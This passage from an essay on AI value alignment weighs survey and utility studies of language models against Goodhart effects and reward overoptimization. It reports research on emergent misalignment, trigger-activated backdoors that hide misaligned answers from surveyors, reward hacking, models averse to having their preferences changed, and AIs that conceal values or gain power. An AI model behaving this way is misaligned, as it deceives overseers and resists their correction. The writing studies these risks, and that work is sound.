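
where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each event half the time, and as the gap grows, the choice becomes nearly certain. A computer finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. The researchers then check whether these numbers predict choices that they left out of the calculation.

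The predictions were better for larger models. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x), which appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. This is decent evidence that the choices came from stable tendencies that weren't confined to the A-or-B format.

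The most widely discussed result concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different groups and fitted a curve for each group X:

U(N people from X) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of one person from the group, and a is how quickly utility rises with the number of people. If two groups have the same a, then one person from the second group is worth as much to the model as N people from the first, where

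N = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a )

By this method, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and both above American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

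"Are all human lives equally valuable?" is a familiar question, and the familiar answer would not have led anyone to expect these choices.

The ratios themselves deserve less trust. Because of the exponential in the formula, they depend heavily on a. Suppose a model offered one Japanese life or one American life chooses the Japanese life 68% of the time, and that the random variation, the square root in the first formula, equals 1. The utility gap is then 0.46, and the exchange rate could be almost anything:

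| Value of a | Choice of the Japanese life, one against one | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 68% | about 100 to 1 |

A tenfold rate could therefore come from a strong preference for one nationality, or from a mild preference in a model whose choices depend only weakly on how many people are involved. That weak dependence would still be a defect, since a logarithmic curve adds as much utility for going from one life to two as for going from a million lives to two million. But it is a different defect from a strong national preference, and a person with a poor feel for large numbers might share it.

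The format also leaves out the answer most people would probably give, that the lives are worth the same. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose "A" whichever event came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". They interpret this as indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and it made the estimated utilities predict other choices better. The correction is sensible, but it works only when the model breaks ties by position. If a model considers two groups equal and a faint association breaks the tie, that association will show up as a preference. The earlier finding in *Mind the Gap*, that many models kept giving neutral answers when they could, suggests that forced choices hide a good deal of indifference.

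The researchers also varied the question's wording, labels and language, and in one test placed it after pages of software engineering work. GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across all these versions. However, the events ranged from asteroid impacts to kayaks, so the correlation mostly reflects the large differences between them. It could stay high even if the small gaps between nationalities, on which the exchange rates depend, changed from version to version.

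Later tests with a similar method gave mixed results. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white lives about a twentieth as much as the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued every group differently, and it valued saving a white person from a terminal illness about an eighth as much as saving a black person. Grok 4 Fast was roughly even across both race and sex. The person who ran these tests suspected that only Grok's pattern was deliberate. The variation between developers suggests that training can change these tendencies greatly, whether or not anyone intends it to. These ratios have the same weakness as the original ones.

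The most serious gap in the evidence about the human range is that Mazeika and colleagues had no human respondents. They compared models with politicians simulated by another language model. The study therefore doesn't show whether a sample of people, forced to choose between strangers of different nationalities thousands of times, would produce even or lopsided rates.

Some of Mazeika and colleagues' results concern power and the treatment of AIs, which surveys rarely cover. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. Both tendencies would matter a great deal in an AI that nobody could correct, and no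 one could have predicted either from a model's answers on familiar survey topics such as divorce.

### Choosing between whole lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides a better human comparison. The study used 28 short life stories, each running from birth to death and covering work, family, friends and hobbies. In one, a country musician tours with her brothers, never marries, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied features such as income and age at death, then showed people pairs of stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 was given the same pairs and told to answer as an American adult. The human results were not yet public, so the model could not have memorized them.

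| Comparison | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 and a person | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 and a person, when the model reasoned first | 0.36 | 68% |
| One person, asked again four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, asked again | 0.83 | 92% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because the model answers more consistently. Abdel Haq and colleagues separate consistency from knowledge with a simple model of noise. If a person answers at random with probability p each time, both of her answers reflect her real preference with probability (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.49 gives p = 0.30, so people behave as if they answered at random 30% of the time. After allowing for noise, they estimate that about 80% of people share the majority's real preference in a typical pair. GPT-5.4 identified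 the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs, or 92% when it reasoned first, though both estimates are too uncertain to rule out 100%.

This is good evidence that a model can extend what it has learned to choices that no published survey covers. The model also matched people on the overall value of each story's circumstances, which the researchers expressed in terms of income. When it answered directly, its values rose almost one for one with people's.

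The agreement was weaker on particular trade-offs. GPT-5.4 predicted individual choices better when it reasoned first, but its trade-off between income and longevity became less human. The study's estimates imply that it valued extra years of life, measured in income, at more than twice the human rate after reasoning and about one and a half times the human rate when it answered directly. The difference from the human rate was statistically significant for the reasoned answers but not for the direct ones. In the restaurant example from Cross and colleagues, the harm comes from this kind of error, a wrong rate of exchange between two goods.

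When GPT-5.4 answered directly, seeing a story first affected it about five times as strongly as it affected people, and in the opposite direction. Randomizing the order removes this effect from the averages, but a system that makes one important decision gets the options in only one order.

Even this task is only partly unfamiliar. Nobody chooses between two complete lives, but novels, obituaries and conversations contain many judgments about marriages, careers and early deaths. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to answer as an American would, so the results show how well it predicts people's preferences, not what it would choose for itself.

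The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as longevity, money, work and risk, along with basic demographic facts. This did not meaningfully improve its predictions of that person's choices. The model may have made poor use of the answers, and eight questions are not many. But if people's answers strongly predicted their choices, a good predictor should have improved at least somewhat when given them.

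### When further training changes the answers

A survey describes a model at the time of the survey, and developers often train it further afterwards. In early 2025, a team led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported the results of training GPT-4o on several thousand programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. None of the examples dealt with politics or morality. Yet the trained model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, it gave such answers about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did.

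The model didn't change in this way when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the meaning of the examples mattered as well as the code. One explanation is that the hidden security holes were evidence of the assistant's character, and the model generalized from one kind of bad conduct to others. Later researchers produced the same effect with other narrow training data, such as bad medical advice. A group at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

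Mazeika and colleagues changed a small Llama model's preferences by training it to match the choices of simulated panels of American citizens. A language model played the citizens, and the panels chose between events. The Llama model's agreement with the panels' majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it hadn't seen in training. The test was fairly easy, because the new questions were different pairings from the same list of 373 events.

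A passing survey result therefore can't be assumed to hold after a model has more training, even on something as remote from politics as code. Researchers can easily survey the new version, though. Emergent misalignment is mildly encouraging here, because the model's stated opinions got worse along with its conduct. If bad values usually showed up in stated opinions, human-like survey answers would be fairly strong evidence that a model didn't have them.

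But Betley's team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the phrase was present. Anyone who surveyed it without knowing the phrase would have found normal opinions. An unfamiliar situation could in principle have the same effect as the phrase, although we can't infer from a planted trigger how often ordinary training would produce one by accident.

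### Is there a human range for strange cases?

One reply is that this standard may be unfair. The life stories show that models do generalize, and people are not reliable in unfamiliar cases either. The Americans in that study chose differently 26% of the time when they saw the same pair of lives four weeks later. The four students who rated restrictions on human rights for Samway and colleagues agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. We should not expect people to answer questions about the voting rights of copied minds any more consistently.

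Alexander makes the same observation about himself. His moral intuitions favor actions that satisfy several principles at once, and such actions are easy to find in ordinary life. When the principles conflict, every option violates something he cares about, and he finds them all repugnant. He thinks working out a morality for such cases may be harder than discovering which morality people actually use, and perhaps impossible.

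If people have no settled answers to a question, even the distribution of their answers may mostly reflect how the question was worded. If so, comparing a model's answers with that distribution could neither reassure someone worried about the model's choices in such cases nor show that the model is alien.

Researchers could test how far this is true by asking people and models the same unfamiliar questions twice, in several wordings, with time to think in between. Where people's answers became stable, researchers could compare the models' answers with the human range. Where they didn't, researchers could compare how people and models handle not knowing. Many people would probably put off an irreversible decision, consult others or refuse to decide alone. An instruction to reply only "A" or "B" prevents a model from doing any of these.

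## What does strong optimization do to a small difference in values?

Even if a model judged strange cases much as people do, with only small errors, the fragility argument would still apply, because strong optimization can turn a tiny error into a total loss. It can also leave a larger error almost harmless, and you can't predict which will happen from the size of the error on ordinary questions.

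### Two goods and a budget

Imagine that people care about only two goods, say food and company. If a life contains an amount a of one and b of the other, its value to people is

V = √(ab)

People need both goods, so V is zero if either is missing. Two models have learned slightly different value functions. Model 1 takes the average, U₁ = (a + b)/2. Model 2 multiplies the goods, as people do, but with slightly unequal weights, U₂ = a^0.55 × b^0.45. Both models then answer a survey about two ordinary lives.

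| Amounts of a and b | Human value V | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | 9.95 | 10.00 | 9.85 |
| 8 and 10 | 8.94 | 9.00 | 8.85 |

Model 1 is off by 0.05 or 0.06, and Model 2 by about 0.10. Both prefer the first life, as people do, so a multiple-choice question would not reveal either model's error. Judging by the numbers, Model 1 looks closer to us.

Now give each model 100 to spend, when a unit of a costs 1 and a unit of b costs 1.01.

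| Who spends the money | Amount of a | Amount of b | Human value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 50 | 49.5 | 49.75 |
| Model 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 55 | 44.6 | 49.50 |

Model 1 assigns the same value to a unit of either good, so a price difference of one per cent is enough to make it spend everything on a. By its own standard, this scores 50, compared with 49.75 for the person's choice, but it destroys everything people care about. Model 2, which looked worse in the survey, leaves people half of one per cent worse off.

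This happens because Model 1 learned the average of a and b but not the effect of the gap between them. If m is the average and g is the gap, human value is exactly √(m² − g²/4), which is very nearly m − g²/(8m) when the gap is small. Model 1 lacks the second term, which is only 0.05 at (9, 11). At (5, 15), where the gap is five times as wide, its error is already 1.34. A search for the highest average does nothing to keep the gap small, and at these prices the average is highest when the gap is as wide as possible.

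A better survey question would have exposed Model 1's error. Suppose the survey had offered a choice between (8, 12) and (9.9, 9.9). People prefer the second, by 9.90 to 9.80. Model 2 also scores the second higher, by 9.90 to 9.60, but Model 1 scores the first higher, by 10.0 to 9.9. Well-chosen questions can therefore reveal a dangerous error without using extreme options. But whoever writes such a question must already suspect that a model might ignore balance, and real human values have far more than two ingredients whose balance could matter.

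### Extremal Goodhart

Model 1's failure is a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, can lead to disappointing results but not disastrous ones. An employer who hires the applicants with the highest test scores selects partly for skill and partly for luck on the day. Those applicants will be less skilled than their scores suggest but still above average, and a stricter cutoff will still select better people. If skill and luck vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, half of any extra score reflects skill, on average.

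Extremal Goodhart is more serious. Situations where the proxy takes an extreme value may be very different from the ordinary ones where people saw it track the goal, so selecting for the proxy can lead to situations where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One is model insufficiency, in which someone learns a simplified relationship that is roughly right in the region they observed. They might fit a straight line to a curve because the curvature there is too slight to notice, and selection then moves to a region where the curvature is large. This is Model 1's error, since the average is the best straight-line approximation to √(ab) when a and b are equal.

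The other is a change in regime, in which the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. A wind gauge that is accurate up to its design limit may read too low above it. In the example, suppose a third model scored a life as √(ab) when b was at least 1 and as a when b was lower. It would agree with people on every question so far, including the one where Model 1 went wrong, and on any other question about lives with a decent amount of both goods. But it would spend the whole budget on a.

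*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. But random noise isn't always benign. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. They call the law weak when over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. Long-tailed errors, where enormous mistakes are rare but not negligible, favour such failures, and a survey of a hundred typical questions is a poor way to measure how often those mistakes occur.

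### Leaving something out

In Yudkowsky's examples, such as the mind without boredom, an ingredient of value is missing altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission is ruinous. In its model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot is given a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it changes the world to increase that proxy for as long as it can.

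They first show that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because keeping it any higher would use resources that could raise the proxy a little further. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Pick any level of human utility, however low. Optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to that level or below it if two things are true:

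- The possible states with at least a given utility always form a compact set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is also necessary for the loss to be guaranteed for every incomplete proxy. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if returns diminish, meaning that as an attribute grows, how much each further unit matters to people, relative to the resources it takes, falls toward zero.

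Their own example shows how much depends on the second condition. A website ranks its content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If all four start at 5, utility is 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 each and let the others fall to zero, for a utility of 14.1. People lose about 30% of the utility rather than all of it, because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero and people can survive zero in this example. If zero wellbeing meant that everyone was dead, adding the four would be the wrong way to calculate utility.

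The theorem fits language models less well than it fits a handwritten list of goals. A model trained on most of what people have written is unlikely to give no weight to something people constantly mention, which is Grace's point about faces without noses. But Model 1 reduces human value to zero without omitting anything. It gives both goods equal weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### What happens to models under pressure

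Developers run a mild version of this experiment whenever they post-train a model on human rankings. They first train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to give answers that score well. The reward model is a proxy with errors, so the theory predicts that optimizing too hard for its score will make the answers worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this at OpenAI with models that are now very old. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its "gold" scores were correct by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized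 a language model against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, many small adjustments to the language model make high-scoring answers more common.

The proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started:

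best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimization and β the harm that builds up later. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

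Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart, because under the usual assumptions regressional Goodhart alone would never lower it. They give the example of a proxy that learns that longer answers are better, which is true of typical answers but false of very long ones.

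The paper acknowledges that its setup leaves out any difference between what people mark as better and what they really want, as well as any system clever enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers is also a very small search by the standards of the fragility argument.

Later work has found the same pattern with newer training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested models trained on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) on questions unlike those in training. In one medical run, the true score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell slightly while the proxy climbed to 72%. The final gap between the two implies a true score of about 28%. In a science run, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

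Some runs do not have the early rise. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of a model trained for legal reasoning, accuracy on one set of held-out questions dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 while the proxy reward improved. By the end of training, 141 of 320 questions in a larger set had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also grown longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

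But an imperfect proxy does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so no amount of selection makes the results worse. The paper also reviews a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that true quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimization favours.

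How much optimization can a given amount of human feedback support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among options whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons people have made, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of options relevant to a given prompt, the improvement over the starting model is at most

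σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern closely fitted the results of tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K, the allowance for optimization, should grow like log(pM), where pM is the number of relevant comparisons. A larger K risks over-optimizing the proxy. Best-of-n sampling uses roughly log n of that allowance, so the number of options a system can safely search grows only in proportion to pM. By that rule, searching a trillion options would need hundreds of billions of comparisons. The rule is probably too pessimistic for a system that understands why people prefer what they prefer, because it assumes that rewards are independent, so learning about one option reveals nothing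 about the next.

### Does learning find the right measure of distance?

In the example with two goods, Model 1 is closer to people on the distance a survey measures, but much further away on the one that matters. This distinction was central to a discussion that followed a 2019 online post by Grace. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought that people usually oversimplify the fragility argument. He took its point to be that nobody knows which measure of distance is relevant, or how to write it down, rather than that any distance between a description and true goodness is fatal. Two outcomes that look alike in a network's internal representation may be disastrously different to a person, and many mathematically simple measures do make value fragile.

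Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning seems very good at finding suitable measures of distance. Simple hand-written rules for vision or speech recognition would be fragile too, yet learned systems do these tasks well. He wasn't much troubled by doctored images that fool a classifier, because he blamed such mistakes on poor data. He expected that a system trained on richer data, perhaps with touch and sound and a chance to interact with the world, would learn roughly the human concept of a tree.

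Wentworth did not dispute the prediction about trees, but he doubted that it would carry over to values, and he wanted a way to verify that a machine's concept matched ours. He said an engineer building the world's largest bridge would insist on simulations rather than rely on the record of smaller bridges, however good it was. Shah answered that he was predicting what would happen, not offering a guarantee. Another participant added that verification is only a means, and that what matters is whether AI turns out well.

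Shah and Wentworth agreed more than it first appears. Shah accepted that freezing a learned representation of human values and then greatly increasing the agent's abilities would be reasonably likely to go badly. His optimism depended on the agent continuing to learn. He also preferred a system that tries to help, as a personal assistant can without fully knowing your values, to one that guesses people's values and optimizes them. Wentworth thought this only moved the difficulty, because "helping" depends on notions of wanting and agency that nobody can formalize either.

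Survey results since then mostly favour Shah on familiar cases. They don't address Wentworth's demand, because a model that matches people's answers to a list of questions may still have values that lead to bad outcomes under strong optimization.

Someone else in the discussion proposed a test that does address extremes. Doctored images come from an adversary searching for a classifier's mistakes, whereas an AI that optimizes the world is looking for what it likes best. The test is therefore to find the image that a cat classifier scores as most cat-like and see whether it looks like a cat to us. If it does, an AI's ideal future might look good to us as well. The participant then found that simply adjusting an image to maximize a network's response tends to produce noise and meaningless fine patterns, much as Jenner and Treutlein reported for the most face-like face.

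The analogy is imperfect, because an image classifier of that period learned from labelled photographs and wasn't trained to handle pictures that no camera would take. Researchers could run a closer test on language models by searching over written descriptions of societies for the one a model rates highest, then asking a sample of people what they think of it. The search might find odd wording that earns a high rating rather than an odd society, but even this would show that the ratings are unreliable under strong optimization.

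Wentworth also suggested when a slightly wrong value function would be harmless. Near the best outcome, people hardly notice some kinds of change but care a great deal about others. If the available options differ only in ways people hardly notice, any of them is nearly ideal. In the two-goods example, an agent with Model 1's values would do no harm if it could change the total budget but not the balance between the goods.

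### Diminishing returns

Model 2 never gives up one good entirely for the other, because each extra unit of a good adds less value than the last. A general version of Model 2 puts a weight s on the first good and 1 − s on the second. Whatever the prices, its spending leaves people with a fraction 2√(s(1 − s)) of the value they could have had.

| Weight on a (people's own weight is 0.5) | Share of possible human value kept |
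|---|---|
| 0.55 | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 20% |
| 1 | 0% |

An agent that gives a nine times the weight of b still leaves people 60% of what they could have had. This is a strong reply to the idea that every small error is fatal, and it limits the damage from wrong rates of exchange like the one in the restaurant example from Cross and colleagues. But the result holds only if the AI has diminishing returns in everything people need. Diminishing returns in people's own values do not help, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model they make neglect so harmful.

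A related hope is that an AI might have diminishing returns in resources as a whole, so that it gets 99% of what it wants from a small share of the world and has little reason to take the rest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this could make an important difference to an AI's incentives. But he notes that the last 1% might be reason enough if taking over were extremely easy, and that if an AI has several goals, the one that benefits most from extra resources will eventually determine most of how it uses them.

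### Stopping short of the maximum

The loss in the example also depends on how hard Model 1 searches. Suppose it ranks every way of dividing its 100 between the two goods and picks at random from the highest-ranked divisions, as a quantilizer would.

| Model 1 picks at random from | Average human value |
|---|---|
| all divisions | 39.1 |
| the best half | 39.1 |
| the best quarter | 30.6 |
| the best tenth | 20.3 |
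| the best hundredth | 6.6 |
| the single best | 0 |

Spending the money at random serves people far better than Model 1's most careful spending. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. They acknowledge that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives are benign, and that developers can typically fix the objective.

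Catastrophe needs a definition, because an agent can fall short of the best outcome without doing any damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference points: the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The second is typically far lower because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and a catastrophic agent undoes those arrangements.

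Setting the right limit on optimization requires some idea of how wrong the AI's values are, which is the thing in doubt. For Model 2, stopping early would sacrifice value for no reason, while for Model 1, even the best tenth is too narrow. Limiting optimization also makes an agent less useful. A cure for a disease is rare among all possible molecules, and an agent that picks only typical ones will not find it. Still, the table suggests that a future less optimized by the AI's standard can be much better by ours, which offers an answer to Carlsmith's question of how a less optimized future could be desirable at all.

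A world of many AIs with different values may not have the same restraining effect. Carlsmith finds it a common intuition that the AIs would keep one another from going to extremes, but has not found a strong argument for it. If the AIs simply divided the universe among themselves, each could optimize its own part as hard as a single ruler would, and combining futures that people find worthless would not make them valuable.

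### Correcting the values along the way

Cross and colleagues allow only a single test, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens when people can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off at once, which gains nothing. If it never wastes anything, people can do much better by giving it a new proxy at each step, made of the attributes they currently care about most. Small enough changes that improve the proxy then also benefit people, so they must intervene often enough to keep up with how quickly the robot changes the world. If the robot can also leave all unmentioned attributes untouched, repeated correction leads to the best possible outcome.

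The curves of Gao and colleagues point the same way. If developers spread the optimization over k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With ten rounds, the model can then move ten times as far before the gold score peaks. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which Gao and colleagues had not checked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of later research, also reports that updated human feedback slows over-optimization, but that the gains shrink with each repetition.

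Grace's 2019 post mainly argued that if an AI doesn't take control abruptly, the outcome depends on how fast people can correct AI systems in the world at large compared with how fast those systems gain influence. She thought the answer depended on the size of different effects and wasn't obviously bad. The two-goods arithmetic supports her in one respect, because Model 1's spending plan would look appalling long before the last unit of company disappeared, and anyone able to change the plan would do so.

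One participant objected that this fails for an AI that is hiding its values, like the monster in Grace's later essay, because training no longer keeps its real goal near the intended one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their solution also requires a robot that does not hinder people from changing its proxy. Correction therefore depends on one part of the AI's values, its willingness to accept correction, being close to right from the start.

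### Does slightly distorted helpfulness have to diverge?

Carlsmith's example is the assistant from the first section, whose idea of being helpful, harmless and honest is slightly skewed. He also compares someone who wants the highest total wellbeing with someone who wants the highest average. When their options are limited, the two will often choose the same one, just as Alexander's moral theories agree about everyday life. Carlsmith believes that some extremity is needed to break such correlations, but he considers it an open question how much is needed and for which differences in values.

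The experiments on reward models partly answer this question. The proxies were slightly distorted standards of helpfulness, and searching through thousands of answers was enough to make their scores diverge from the gold standard's. But the result was a worse answer to a prompt, and developers could stop training when the gold-standard score peaked. A finished assistant with the same distorted standard also differs from these experiments because it doesn't answer a question by comparing thousands of candidate replies and sending the one it scores highest.

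Helpfulness also includes asking when unsure, telling people what you plan to do, and stopping when they object, so each decision gives a helpful assistant new evidence about what people want. Distorted taste in prose would do little harm in such an assistant, however capable it became, but a distorted idea of what counts as a person's agreement could do great harm, because the assistant would keep optimizing when it should stop and ask.

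## Do the same doubts apply to human beings?

We judge most people as we judge a chatbot, by how they behave in ordinary situations. If your neighbour returns a lost wallet and sits with her dying parent, you may conclude that she is decent. But neither of you has seen what she would do with enormous power. If a model's sensible answers to familiar questions tell us little about how it would use such power, her everyday behaviour may tell us just as little about how she would use it.

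### An argument with no obvious limit

Carlsmith pursues this thought in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence, and the deeper kind extends that mistrust to other people.

He bases the case for fragility on extremal Goodhart. He argues that if an optimizer's values agree with ours only on familiar options, we should expect the outcome it chooses to be worth about as much to us as a random arrangement of matter. Nothing in this reasoning is specific to machines, and it sets no minimum for how different the two sets of values must be. Carlsmith asks how many humans it would apply to as well as AIs.

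The futures Yudkowsky considers ruined include one in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever and one in which they enjoy themselves without any contact with reality. Several of Carlsmith's friends endorse values that allow such futures. If they would still endorse those values on reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standard.

Carlsmith's other example is two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over suffering, and negative utilitarians mainly want as little suffering as possible. The two groups have the same kind of bodies and brains, think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities. Carlsmith says that if each had unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would seek "Bliss" and the negative utilitarians would seek "Nothingness".

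But a difference in values can mean a huge loss for one side and none for the other. A classical utilitarian scores a future as its total pleasure minus its total suffering, while the strictest kind of negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, as a negative. Both give an empty universe a score of 0. That is the best score the negative utilitarian can give, but the classical utilitarian would see an enormous loss of possible pleasure. A universe of pure bliss, with no suffering, also scores 0 for the negative utilitarian, so she would lose nothing if the classical utilitarian got that universe instead.

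Carlsmith suspects that even classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best, and then regard one another's ideal universes as worthless. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning implies that you couldn't trust even yourself after a book or a bout of indigestion had slightly changed your values. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. He says that to avoid the extreme conclusion, we have to change one of the assumptions behind it, such as how hard the future will be optimized, or add one, such as that people's values converge.

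AI Impacts uses the same point to argue that AI would be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. With far more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss. If AI lets particular people bring about the futures they want, the result could be catastrophic by most other people's standards. The example shows that such a catastrophe is possible, but not how likely it is, since few utilitarians or Christians apply their beliefs with so little restraint.

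### The dilemma

Human-like survey answers offer limited comfort whether or not small differences between people's values are ruinous under strong optimization. If they are, it is little comfort that an AI's values fall within the range individual people hold, because most people's values would also ruin the future if strongly optimized. The problem is then not special to AI. If the differences are not ruinous, being within the human range matters a great deal, but the AI has to be within it for important decisions, and surveys ask about other things.

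A short calculation shows how much depends on which of these is true. As in Grace's region argument, let w be the value to you of a future shaped by a typical other person, where a future shaped by you is worth 1. Let q be the probability that the AI is inside the human range in the cases that matter, and suppose a future shaped by an AI outside it is worth nothing. The expected value of a future shaped by the AI is then q × w. Suppose human-like survey answers raise q from 50% to 64%, as in the earlier example with hidden errors.

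| Worth of another person's future (w) | AI's future before the survey | AI's future after the survey | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.576 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0064 | 0.0014 |

The same evidence counts for 90 times as much in the first row as in the last, so its importance depends on a fact about human beings that we can't learn by surveying a model. Carlsmith points out that we can also reason in the other direction. If extremal Goodhart does little damage between humans, that is a clue to how much damage it would do between humans and various kinds of AI.

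### How much would you lose?

Nobody has had enough power to test this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a way to measure w. They value a future by the gambles you would accept in exchange for it. Extinction counts as 0, and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which they call a best feasible future, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if you would be indifferent between getting it for certain and a coin toss that leads to either a best feasible future or extinction. If a future shaped by your neighbour is worth 0.01 to you, you would swap it for a 2% chance of a best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction.

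Most people would refuse that swap. They would probably also refuse to risk what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives without war. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit it isn't intuitively obvious that such a future is worth less than half as much as the best one. But they conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that on those views only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

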